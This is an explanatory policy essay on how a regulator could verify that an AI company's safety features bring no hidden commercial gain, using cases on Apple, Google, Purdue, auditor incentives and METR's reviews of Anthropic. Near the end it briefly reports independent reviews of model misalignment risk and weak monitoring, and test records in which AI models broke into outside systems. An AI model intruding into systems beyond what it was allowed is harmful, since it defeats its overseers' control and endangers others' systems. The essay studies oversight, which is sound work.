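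Federal prosecutors indicted Indivior in 2019, and the Justice Department alleged that its executives knew the "primary reason" for withdrawing the tablets was to delay generics. Reckitt paid $700 million to settle civil claims and, according to HealthLeaders, forfeited another $647 million under an agreement that spared it prosecution. Reckitt denied all wrongdoing and said it had "acted lawfully at all times", as quoted in iNFOnews' *Reckitt Benckiser pays $1.4 billion in opioid settlement*. In July 2020 an Indivior subsidiary pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the Massachusetts Medicaid programme about the film's safety around children.

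That plea concerned the company's claims about the film, not its reasons for withdrawing the tablets. No court in these federal cases ruled on its purpose. The authorities made the most progress on the claim that the film was safer for children, which they could check against data. The timing of the withdrawal was suspicious, but it didn't prove a commercial motive, because a company can discover a real danger at a convenient time.

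The alternatives the company passed over are better evidence of its purpose. The film came in single-dose child-resistant pouches, while the tablets came in bottles. In its petition, the company asked the FDA to require single-dose packaging for generic tablets, so it evidently thought tablets could be packed that way. It could have repackaged its own tablets and kept selling them, which would have protected children from open bottles without moving patients to the patented film.

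### Evidence inside an AI company

The Volcker conditions translate into five kinds of evidence that an AI company often produces anyway.

A launch memo can cover the first two conditions. For the crisis detector, the company might write that 100,000 users a month are in crisis, that 80% of the assistant's replies to them are safe in tests, and that the detector should raise this to 90%. The company would date the memo before release, and the regulator could later compare it with the results. A goal such as "improve wellbeing" would be too vague, because it doesn't identify a risk that anyone could check.

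Pay is harder to disguise, because employees respond to it. The detector team has a reason to make the detector sensitive if its bonuses shrink when it misses crisis conversations, and a reason to make it unobtrusive if they depend on daily users. A regulator would want to see documents like the one in which OpenAI's Nick Turley circulated a goal of 5% more daily users in 2025, and to know whether anyone's bonus depended on that goal. But many employees of AI companies also own shares, which gain value when the company does, whatever the bonus plan rewards. If the assistant's maker is worth $24 billion, an engineer with 0.01% of it has a stake of $2.4 million, and gains $24,000 from a feature that raises the company's value by 1%.

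The options a company rejected can show how it weighed safety against money. Suppose it tested two detectors. One caught 95% of crisis conversations and lowered revenue by 0.2%. The other caught 90% and raised revenue by 0.1%. The company released the second, which brought in $3.6 million a year more than the first but missed 5,000 more crisis conversations a month, or 60,000 a year. In effect, the company accepted $60 for each additional missed conversation. There may be an innocent explanation, such as fewer false alarms, but the company should be able to show that it considered this at the time.

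What the company does after release also helps show its purpose. If usage falls and the company keeps the detector at full strength, it is accepting a loss, which is better evidence than any memo. The regulator has to check that the loss is real, since Character.AI may have saved money by losing young users. If the company quietly makes a working detector less sensitive after usage falls, protection was probably not its main concern. This evidence comes too late to decide whether the change should skip review, but it could affect how much the regulator trusts the company's next filing.

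Forecasts for investors help because the company wants investors to expect a lot of revenue from the memory feature and the regulator to expect none. If it tells investors that memory will add 1% to subscriptions, it can't easily tell the regulator that the feature is purely protective. The absence of a forecast is weaker evidence, because companies rarely give investors a figure for each feature, and a company that knows the regulator will read its presentations can leave the figure out. Giving investors and the regulator the same account doesn't prove that the account is true either. In April 2012 JPMorgan gave investors the same reassuring description of the portfolio as a hedge that it gave its regulator.

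### Where evidence of purpose fails

Companies usually have mixed motives. The Volcker approach makes these easier to handle because the regulator asks which parts of a design the protective reason explains. Suppose the crisis detector also sends users a message the next morning asking how they are. This may help someone who was suicidal the night before, and it also brings people back to the app. If the company sends the message once, to people with high crisis scores, protection is enough to explain it. If it sends one every morning for a month to anyone who mentioned a bad day, it probably wants the visits. Many designs will fall between these two, and the regulator will have to guess at their purpose.

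A more serious problem is that companies will learn to write documents for the regulator. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 changes filed as protective are disguised upgrades. Suppose 90% of the genuine changes come with a convincing launch memo, but so do 80% of the upgrades, because a convincing memo is easy to write. Of the 88 changes with convincing memos, 16 are upgrades, so a convincing memo lowers the chance that a change is a disguised upgrade only from 20% to 18%.

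Records that a company needs to run its business are harder to fake because errors in them would harm the business. For example, a bonus plan that rewards the wrong thing would lead staff to build the wrong product. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 changes are genuine and 20 are upgrades. If bonus plans, test results and investor forecasts look clean for 90% of the genuine changes but only 30% of the upgrades, then 78 changes look clean, and only 6 of those, or about 8%, are upgrades. A regulator should therefore prefer records that the company relies on.

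Even these records may become less informative once regulators start using them. If a feature can lose its exemption because of one sentence about revenue in a memo, managers will discuss revenue by phone, or send the memo through lawyers so that it becomes confidential legal advice. This deprives the regulator of evidence and the company of a useful record of its own decisions. The Volcker rule partly avoids this by making certain records compulsory, so that a missing record is itself a violation. An AI rule could similarly require a revenue forecast for every change, without disqualifying a change merely because its forecast is above zero.

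Finally, a company may intend only to protect people and still make a lot of money. If the crisis detector unexpectedly brought in $12 million a year, every memo, bonus plan and forecast would still support the company's account. Whether the detector should keep its exemption depends on what the exemption is for. A regulator that wants to catch relabelled upgrades would have no reason to object, since the company relabelled nothing, but one that promised the public no commercial benefit would have to object, and it could not have predicted the revenue from evidence of purpose.

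The company may also acquire a commercial purpose after it introduces the detector. Once it knows that the detector earns $12 million, that knowledge could influence any decision to extend it to more users or make it more prominent. JPMorgan's portfolio may well have started as a real hedge, and an inquiry at that point might have cleared it. The regulator would therefore need to re-examine the company's purpose each time it expands a protective feature.

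## Gains in other products and markets

A protective change can benefit a company commercially without increasing revenue from the changed product. It can move business to another of the company's products, weaken a competitor or earn a legal privilege. Regulators have dealt with such changes at Apple, Google and Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, and each company gave a plausible protective reason.

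### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy has required iPhone apps to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. The policy restricts access to an identifier that Apple gives each device. Advertisers use this identifier to recognise the same phone in different apps and to check whether an advertisement led to a download. The app must ask for permission with a prompt that Apple largely wrote. Unless the user agrees, the app receives a string of zeros instead of the identifier, and Apple's rules forbid it to identify the phone in any other way.

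Before 2021, tracking was on by default. Only 20–25% of Italian iPhone users had switched it off in the settings, according to Apple data in the Italian competition authority's full decision on the policy (AGCM, *Bollettino Settimanale*, 2025). Apple estimates that 45–50% of users agreed to the prompt in its first two years, so at least half refused. A study cited in the decision found that outside companies' ability to track iPhone users in Italy fell from about 72% to 28%. This is good evidence that the prompt protected privacy.

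It also cost advertisers and publishers money. In the same study, the price of a thousand advertisement views in Italian iPhone apps fell by about 18%. Meta, which brought the complaint in Italy, put the fall at 9% relative to similar campaigns on Android phones. Its consultants estimated that Facebook and Instagram together lost $309 million of European advertising revenue in December 2021, but that figure depends on their model of what Meta would otherwise have earned.

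Apple also sells advertisements, mainly in its App Store. It chooses them using data from its own services, so it doesn't need the identifier or have to show the prompt. Between April and September 2021, the share of iPhone app installations credited to Apple's advertising service rose from just over 20% to 60%. Apple's advertising revenue in Italy grew by about 64% in 2021 and again in 2022, then fell by 8.5% in 2023.

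These figures only compare the periods before and after the prompt, so they don't isolate its effect. Apple opened a new advertising slot in the App Store one month after introducing the prompt and added more in October 2022. The jump in installations may also be partly an artefact of measurement, because competitors that lost the identifier found it harder to prove that their advertisements had worked. AGCM nevertheless concluded that the policy had benefited Apple's advertising business through higher revenue and more advertisements.

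Suppose a regulator applied to Apple the margin of 0.1% of revenue used earlier for the example assistant. Advertising rose from 0.62% of Apple's Italian revenue in 2020 to 1.18% in 2022. Apple would pass if the prompt caused a tenth of that rise, a gain of about 0.06% of revenue, but fail if it caused half, a gain of 0.28%. The regulator couldn't determine from the published figures which share is closer to the truth.

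The amount a rival loses doesn't reliably show how much the company gains. Apple's advertising earned $4.7 billion worldwide in 2022, or about $390 million a month, and Europe provides about a quarter of Apple's total revenue. If Europe's share of its advertising revenue is the same, Apple earned about $100 million a month from advertising there, so it can have captured at most a third of what Meta says it lost in Europe.

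Apple could also gain through commissions. It often takes a share when users pay for an app or for something inside it, but generally gets nothing from an app's advertising. If the prompt made advertising less profitable and developers charged users instead, Apple would collect more. Meta reported that the share of new iPhone apps with a paid model rose from 17% to 21%, while on Android it stayed at about 10%. However, a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, described in PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, compared with apps in Google's store. The two figures measure different things, and an upfront price is only one way to charge, but Kesler's is more independent. Apple's gain from commissions was probably small, at least from upfront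 prices.

### What the competition authorities objected to

France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy's competition authority fined it €98.6 million that December. Neither authority disputed the aim of protecting privacy. In *Targeted advertising*, the French authority accepted that the prompt probably benefited users. The Italian authority accepted that Apple could protect privacy beyond what the law requires.

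Both objected to how Apple made other companies ask users for permission to track them. Apple's prompt doesn't meet the legal requirements for consent, so apps must also show their own consent request. Users therefore have to refuse tracking only once but agree to it twice. For its own advertising, Apple asked only once. Until late 2021 it didn't ask at all, and France's data protection regulator fined it separately for that.

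The authorities then considered whether Apple could have protected users equally well with less harm to other companies. The French data regulator advised that, with small changes, Apple's prompt could also collect the consent the law requires. Users would keep the same protection and see one request instead of two. Italy's competition authority reached the same conclusion, as AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro* (2025) explains.

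Neither authority had to measure what Apple gained. The Italian authority found abuse because Apple imposed the rules unilaterally, and the rules harmed its business partners and were disproportionate to their aim. An AI regulator could also test proportionality without estimating revenue, but it would have to find another design that protects people equally well and ask why the company didn't choose it. This wouldn't prove that the change brings no commercial benefit, but it could remove the part of the benefit that protection doesn't require.

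Germany's competition authority took this approach furthest. In February 2025 it raised the concern that Apple's strict requirements applied only to other companies (Bundeskartellamt, 2025). It also thought that Apple's prompt for other companies steered users towards refusing, with a warning hand and the word "tracking", while the prompt for Apple's own advertising steered them towards accepting. The case ended in August 2026 with binding commitments from Apple, but no fine and no finding that it had broken the law. Apple must remove the hand and the word, make the two prompts more alike, and let publishers combine their own consent request with Apple's.

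Apple's deadline is about mid-December 2026, four months from receiving the decision. The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them. They bind Apple only in Germany, but the changes will apply in almost all EU countries, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*.

Critics disagree about whether Germany went too far or not far enough. Reuter argues in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (2026) that the remedy dilutes a warning that had served users well. ZAW, a German advertising association that helped bring the complaint, welcomes the result in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026) but thinks the commitments fall short. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said that it was not trying to get more people to agree. But a prompt without the warning hand symbol may well have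 that effect, so Reuter has a point that the same design provided both the commercial advantage and some of the protection.

Apple said it would appeal against the Italian fine, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). Its French appeal was still undecided in April 2026, when the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the advertising associations that had complained, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

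### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

The French and Italian authorities acted after Apple had changed its phones. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) intervened before Google made its change and supervised tests of the change's commercial effect, which regulators rarely do.

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the user's browser. Third-party cookies come from other companies whose content appears on the page, often advertising firms, which can then recognise the same browser on many sites. In 2020 Google announced that it would remove these cookies from Chrome within two years and replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. One of these tools would let the browser itself work out a user's broad interests and share only those with advertisers.

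Google also runs one of the largest advertising businesses in the world. The CMA feared that its competitors would lose their main way of recognising users while Google could still track them. Under commitments that became binding in February 2022, Google had to:

- consult other companies and publish information about its plans;
- involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in designing the tools;
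- avoid favouring its own advertising business;
- limit its own use of personal data in advertising once the cookies were gone;
- report regularly on whether it was keeping these promises.

Google also had to wait at least 60 days after telling the CMA that it was ready to remove the cookies, so that the regulator could intervene. The CMA described its job as overseeing the design, development and eventual introduction of the tools (CMA, 2022). Google and the CMA published quarterly reports, and the CMA encouraged other companies to comment on Google's, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants to wash its hands of the Privacy Sandbox*.

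The main tests ran in the first half of 2024. Google randomly assigned Chrome browsers to three groups and labelled each browser so that every advertising company could recognise the same groups.

| Group | Share of Chrome browsers | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.75% | Off | On |
| First control | 1% | On | Not used |
| Second control | 0.25% | Off | Off |

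Comparing the treatment group with the first control shows the effect of Google's whole plan. Comparing the two controls shows how much the cookies are worth when nothing replaces them. Comparing the treatment group with the second control shows how much of that value the new tools recover. A test with only one holdback group could not have measured that recovery, so it could not have separated the effect of a bad replacement from the effect of losing the cookies.

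Advertising companies, including Google, ran their normal campaigns across the groups. They reported results to the CMA, such as publishers' revenue per advertisement shown and advertisers' clicks and sales per pound spent. The CMA had published guidance on which measures and comparisons to use, because companies choosing their own could have produced whatever result suited them.

Google reported that publishers using its Ad Manager service lost 34% of their revenue from automated sales with the cookies off and nothing replacing them, and 20% with the cookies off and the tools on. The tools therefore recovered 14 of the 34 percentage points, or about 40% of the loss. Criteo, a competing advertising company, estimated that publishers would lose 60% on average even with the tools. Both companies had an interest in the result, which is a good reason to have more than one tester. The CMA (2025)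 concluded from all the tests that, with the tools as they stood, publishers' revenue would remain materially lower than with cookies.

The design was much better at measuring publishers' losses than Google's gains. Suppose an advertiser spends £1 million a month, £10,000 of which would normally go to the 1% of browsers without cookies. During the test, it could easily move that £10,000 to the other 99%. It couldn't do this once Google removed the cookies for everyone, so the test may have overstated what publishers would lose. The advertiser might then move a large part of its budget to Google's search advertisements, which depend much less on these cookies. A test on 1% of browsers can't measure that shift, because advertisers set their budgets for the whole market.

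Google never made the full change. In July 2024, just after the tests, it said it would keep the cookies and ask users to choose whether to restrict them. In April 2025 it dropped that prompt too. The CMA released Google from the commitments in October 2025, although all fifteen respondents to its consultation objected. They worried, among other things, that Google might change its mind again. The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies, and that it had no evidence of a new plan to remove them. The day it was released from the commitments, Google announced that it was retiring several of the tools.

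The supervision probably protected competition while the plan lasted. It is harder to say whether the supervision also left users with less privacy, because advertisers opposed the plan and the tools performed poorly in the tests. But the process took more than three and a half years, and Chrome users still have third-party cookies by default. An exemption meant to speed up protective changes could not rely on tests like these, except perhaps for a few very large changes.

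### OxyContin's harder tablets

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone over about twelve hours. People who misused it often crushed the tablets and snorted or injected the powder, which delivered the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the tablets with a version that is hard to crush and turns into a thick gel in water.

The new version of OxyContin probably reduced sales at first, because people who wanted to crush the tablets had less reason to buy them. An investigator watching the drug's revenue in 2011 would have had little cause for suspicion. The larger commercial benefit came on 16 April 2013, when the original version's patent protection was due to end. That day the FDA decided that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, and that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

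This mattered because a US company that wants to sell a generic drug usually relies on the FDA's approval of the original. The FDA can't approve generic copies of the original if it finds that the maker withdrew it for safety reasons. Generic companies could still try to copy the new tablets, but Purdue had patents on those too. The FDA also let Purdue describe the new tablets' resistance to abuse on the label, which helped Purdue market them.

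Suppose a drug sells for $2 billion a year and generics would take 80% of its sales. Each year without generics preserves $1.6 billion in sales for the original maker, far more than most safety features could earn by attracting customers. Purdue's gain is harder to calculate, because generic companies might have faced other obstacles and courts later struck down some of the patents on the new tablets. The gain also depended on a decision the FDA made almost three years after the change, so in 2010 Purdue could hope for it but not count on it.

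The FDA didn't grant this protection to every company that asked. It had rejected the petition about Suboxone tablets two months earlier, and in May 2013 it turned down Endo, which had reformulated its painkiller Opana ER. The evidence did not show that Endo's new tablets deterred abuse well enough, and people could still prepare them for injection. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the new tablets because injecting them was harming people. In each case the agency decided by comparing the safety of the products.

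Making a product safer does not necessarily make its users safer. Snorting and injection of OxyContin fell after the tablets were reformulated in 2010. But in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to rise soon afterward. They estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new tablets prevented, there was one more heroin death, so the combined total did not fall.

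Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*. They compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Heroin deaths then rose fastest where misuse had been most common, and the researchers attributed a substantial share of the national increase to the new tablets.

These studies lacked random assignment, so other changes could have affected their results. Heroin was becoming cheaper and easier to find in some places, and several states were closing clinics that prescribed opioids carelessly. If those changes were concentrated in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, the studies' estimates of the harm caused by the new tablets would be too high. Still, two research teams using different methods found that many users had switched drugs. In 2020 most of the FDA's outside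 advisers agreed that the new tablets had reduced snorting and injection, but not that they had reduced overdoses.

The same could happen with the example assistant if its crisis detector interrupts people so clumsily that they move to a chatbot with no safeguards. The company would record fewer dangerous conversations and might appear to have given up users for safety. An investigator would need to follow those users to find out whether anyone was better off.

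### Choosing the products, rivals and period

An investigator who chooses what to count after seeing the figures can make almost any change look profitable or unprofitable. Apple gains nothing from its prompt if the investigator counts only the prompt, but perhaps a great deal if the count includes advertising in the App Store. A study of OxyContin that ended in 2012 would have missed the FDA's decision. The investigator should therefore decide before the release which products, rivals and period to include, and publish the reasons.

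Suppose the maker of the example assistant also lets other companies build apps on its model, and owns a business that checks people's identities. To protect children, it requires all these apps to verify users' ages through that business. The apps have 30 million users and each check costs 50 cents, so the business earns $15 million from the checks in the first year. If apps with 10 million of those users would have bought its checks anyway, the commercial benefit is $10 million, even though the assistant's subscriptions don't change.

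The size of the margin now depends on which revenue the investigator uses. At 0.1% of the assistant's $1.2 billion revenue, the margin is $1.2 million and the change clearly fails. If the whole group earns $50 billion, the margin is $50 million and the same change passes easily. Using the protected product's revenue is stricter and stops a large company from hiding a gain behind the revenue of its other businesses.

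The company could follow the French and Italian approach and let apps use any checking service that meets the same standard of accuracy. Children would be just as well protected, and the company would earn extra money only if developers preferred its service. If it insists on its own service, it should have to explain what other services can't do.

Each business the company owns calls for a different list:

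| Other business | Protective change | Products to count | Rivals to follow | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Every app built on the model must verify ages | Checks sold to those apps, and any later use of the data | Other checking services | From the announcement until the apps' first contracts come up for renewal |
| Advertising | Outside advertisers lose access to data from conversations | The company's own advertisements in all its products | Advertising firms and publishers that used the data | At least one yearly budget cycle, with the date of every new advertising slot |
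| Cloud services | The most capable model runs only on the company's own servers | Computing and storage that customers buy along with the model | Other cloud companies that used to host it | Until customers' existing cloud contracts end, which may take years |

The list of rivals should include small companies as well as those that complain most. Meta had the money to hire economists to estimate its losses. One small Italian developer told AGCM that its advertising revenue on iPhones had fallen by 15–20%, and that it lacked the technical and financial means to adapt. The investigator should also track similar companies that the change doesn't affect, as Kesler did with apps in Google's store.

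Measuring over a longer period captures more of the gains but makes it harder to tell what caused them. Apple's advertising revenue in Italy more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, then rose by only about 3% over the next two years. An investigator who stopped measuring in 2022 would have credited the prompt with growth that may have come from new advertising slots, and one who started that year would have found almost no growth. One solution is to measure at several intervals set in advance, such as six months, two years and five years after the change, and report each result.

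Even a careful list can become out of date. If the assistant's maker buys its first identity business two years after introducing the age check, the original list will not include the gain. The regulator could require the company to add each new business to the list when the company enters that market, and to report whether an earlier protective change sends customers to that business.

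## Who checks, with what access and what penalty

When a regulator asks a company to list every business a protective change might help, it has to trust the company to give a complete list. The other methods also rely on the company, because the experiments, forecasts, accounts and launch memos all come from its systems. Verification therefore depends heavily on how much an outsider can see and what the company loses if the outsider catches it misleading the regulator.

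### The records a checker needs

For the example assistant's crisis detector, the most useful record is the experiment log, which shows the group the company assigned each user to and what that user did and paid afterwards. A checker needs the log to redo the whole analysis, because the company's summary allows little more than checking the arithmetic. The checker also needs revenue for each type of user, since a gain among families or schools can be hidden in the total. The release history shows whether another change reached the same users during the trial.

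A checker can easily miss trials that a company runs but doesn't report. The equivalence test described earlier has at most a 5% chance of passing a change whose true effect is as large as the margin. If the company runs ten such trials on separate groups of users and reports only the most favorable result, the chance that the change passes rises to as much as 40%. Requiring the company to file a plan before each trial solves this only if the checker can find trials that were run without one.

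A few records are outside the company's control. App stores and payment processors keep their own subscription figures, which a checker could use to confirm the totals, but those figures can't show who was in the holdback group.

### Legal powers to demand them

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, comes closest to giving a regulator the experiment logs. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, the European Commission can demand from them the data it needs to monitor compliance, and can make them explain how they design and test their algorithms, which should cover A/B tests. Approved researchers can also request data, but only to study risks to society and how platforms reduce them. Platforms and search engines of this size must also pay for an independent audit every year.

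The law might not cover the example assistant. It has 100 million users worldwide, so it may have fewer than 45 million in the EU, and a chat service isn't clearly a platform or a search engine. Even if the law covers a company, the Commission would have to connect a question about subscriptions to one of the law's existing duties.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. These powers would help a regulator compare two versions of a model, but they are much less useful for finding out who subscribed, because they exist to check compliance with the Act and investigate large-scale risks.

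The FTC can ask about money more directly. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer chatbots to explain how they earn money from users' engagement and how they test for harm. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it has since subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. But the FTC usually investigates only after it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, and it doesn't routinely check claims that companies make to other regulators.

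Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, requires social media companies to publicly disclose their product experiments and statistics on how people use their services, as Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* describes. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, sued on 30 June 2025, the day before the law took effect. It argues that the disclosures violate the companies' right to free speech, according to MLex's *Litigation over the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*. Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) lists the case before Judge Nancy Brasel in the federal court in Minnesota. NetChoice filed a second lawsuit against the state in April 2026, but it concerns warning labels, not experiments, according to NetChoice's *Free Speech Online in Minnesota Doesn’t Need Government Censorship Labels* (2026). The law would be a dependable source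 of evidence only if it survives the first lawsuit, and even then it might not cover chatbot companies.

None of these laws was written to check for commercial benefit. The simplest solution is probably to make access a condition of the exemption, so a company that wants lighter review must agree to keep the four kinds of record and hand them over on request. The duty to keep the records matters as much as the duty to share them, as the judges pointed out to EPA about factories' emissions records.

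### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still write what the client wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. Gujarat already barred auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less than the measurements would have cost.

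The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233 according to 3ie, one of the study's funders, for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
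- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

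The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, mostly at the dirtiest plants. An honest report threatened those plants most, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

This is unusually good evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. Every factory in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment doesn't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped separately.

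The system would be harder to copy for AI, partly because two honest analysts can disagree about what the assistant would have earned without its detector, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Repeat checks would work better if the regulator fixed the method first, so that the second analyst only had to rerun it on the same logs. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors with no ties to the company. Gujarat had many, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models.

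In the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, the company selects and pays the auditor, which was also the main weakness of Gujarat's old system. The Act does bar auditors from selling the company certain other services and from tying their fee to the audit's result.

### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims are the best recent example of an outsider checking a leading AI company. The reviews concern risk rather than revenue, but METR also had to judge claims using evidence the company chose to supply.

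*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

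Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage. They could not confirm that the models were well aligned, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. The unpublished material made them more critical, because the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples suggested that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence implied.

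METR had much more access for a second review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

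A company could describe its revenue in the same way. If the maker of the example assistant estimated that its detector earned $1.18 million a year, it could truthfully report a gain below the $1.2 million margin. A regulator who saw the estimate and its error would know that the true gain could easily be above the margin.

Access to the underlying data also exposes ordinary mistakes. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the company's conclusion, but because of other evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a larger gap, which the company found itself. It had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models broke into outside systems, and found three. While assembling records for METR, it discovered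 a set that the search had missed, which led to a fourth case. A regulator should therefore expect even a cooperative company to hand over incomplete logs at first.

This kind of access takes a lot of work. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly as long as the three-month review that an exemption is supposed to avoid. At that rate, checking 25 releases a year at one company would take about 15 people working full-time.

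METR's independence is also disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. However, it took no payment from Anthropic for the research review and published conclusions that the company can't have welcomed. The lack of payment meets one standard of the Gujarat experiment, but Anthropic chose METR, and nobody with the same access repeats its work.

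### Trade secrets

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the research speed-up but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe which ones mattered, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

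The maker of the example assistant would have a similar complaint. Its experiment logs show which features people will pay for, and a competitor could use the logs to plan its own product. The Digital Services Act allows platforms to object when researchers request data that would expose trade secrets, and to propose other data instead.

A regulator can check the logs without publishing them. It could send an analyst to run an agreed program on the company's own servers and take away only the estimated effect and its margin of error. A second analyst, chosen at random, could repeat the work under the same confidentiality rules. The public would still have to trust the analysts, but it would no longer rely on a single analyst picked by the company.

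### How large the penalty must be

A company that considers only money will make a false claim if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the maker of the example assistant gains $12 million by filing its memory feature as protective. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $120 million to make the claim unprofitable. Returning the $12 million can count towards that total, but the company would still need to lose more than $108 million on top of it.

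The gain should include only what the false claim adds, which may be much less than what the feature earns. If the claim only spares the memory feature a three-month review, the gain is the $3 million calculated earlier, and a penalty above $30 million is enough. The gain is the full $12 million if review would have blocked the feature and the claim keeps it on sale for a year.

Existing caps on fines may be too low. The AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example assistant, 3% is $36 million, so a $12 million gain would be worth the risk unless the chance of detection were above one in three. Under the Digital Services Act's 6% cap, the maximum fine would be $72 million, and the chance of detection would have to be above one in six. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive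 practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

The regulator can raise the chance of detection instead. A 10% chance could mean that it audits 20% of filings, the rate of repeat checks in Gujarat, and that audits expose half of the false ones they cover. If it audited every filing, the chance would be 50% and a penalty above $24 million would be enough. Rewarding employees who report false claims might do the same more cheaply, because the product team usually knows why it built a feature.

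Very large penalties also deter honest companies. Suppose audits cover 20% of filings and wrongly condemn 2% of the honest ones they examine. With a $120 million penalty, each honest filing carries an expected cost of $480,000. The company that makes the crisis detector already loses money on the detector, so it would probably choose ordinary review. The exemption would then attract mainly companies with something to gain from it. A regulator could avoid this by reserving the large penalty for hidden trials, altered logs and false statements, and requiring only repayment when an honest forecast is wrong.

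### Proof first, repayment later or random audits

The procedure determines who bears the risk while nobody knows what a change will earn. If the company has to prove that the change brings no commercial benefit before it gets the exemption, it can't release the detector to everyone until a trial is over. In the earlier calculation, a trial that compares only affected users needs about 3.4% of them in the smaller group. If that group gets the detector for three months while everyone else waits, people in crisis still get the old replies in about 290,000 cases a month. Under ordinary review the figure would be 300,000, so the exemption would help in few cases during the trial. With an advance plan like those the FDA approves, the company could at least avoid repeating the trial for routine retraining.

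With a provisional exemption, the company releases the detector immediately to everyone except the 3.4%, and measures the effect afterwards. Only about 10,000 monthly cases get the old replies. If the gain exceeds the margin, the company repays the gain and the feature goes to full review.

Repayment alone doesn't deter dishonest forecasts, because a company that is caught ends up roughly where it would have been if it had told the truth. It may even keep an advantage, since subscribers who joined early tend to stay. The regulator would have to add a surcharge for dishonesty.

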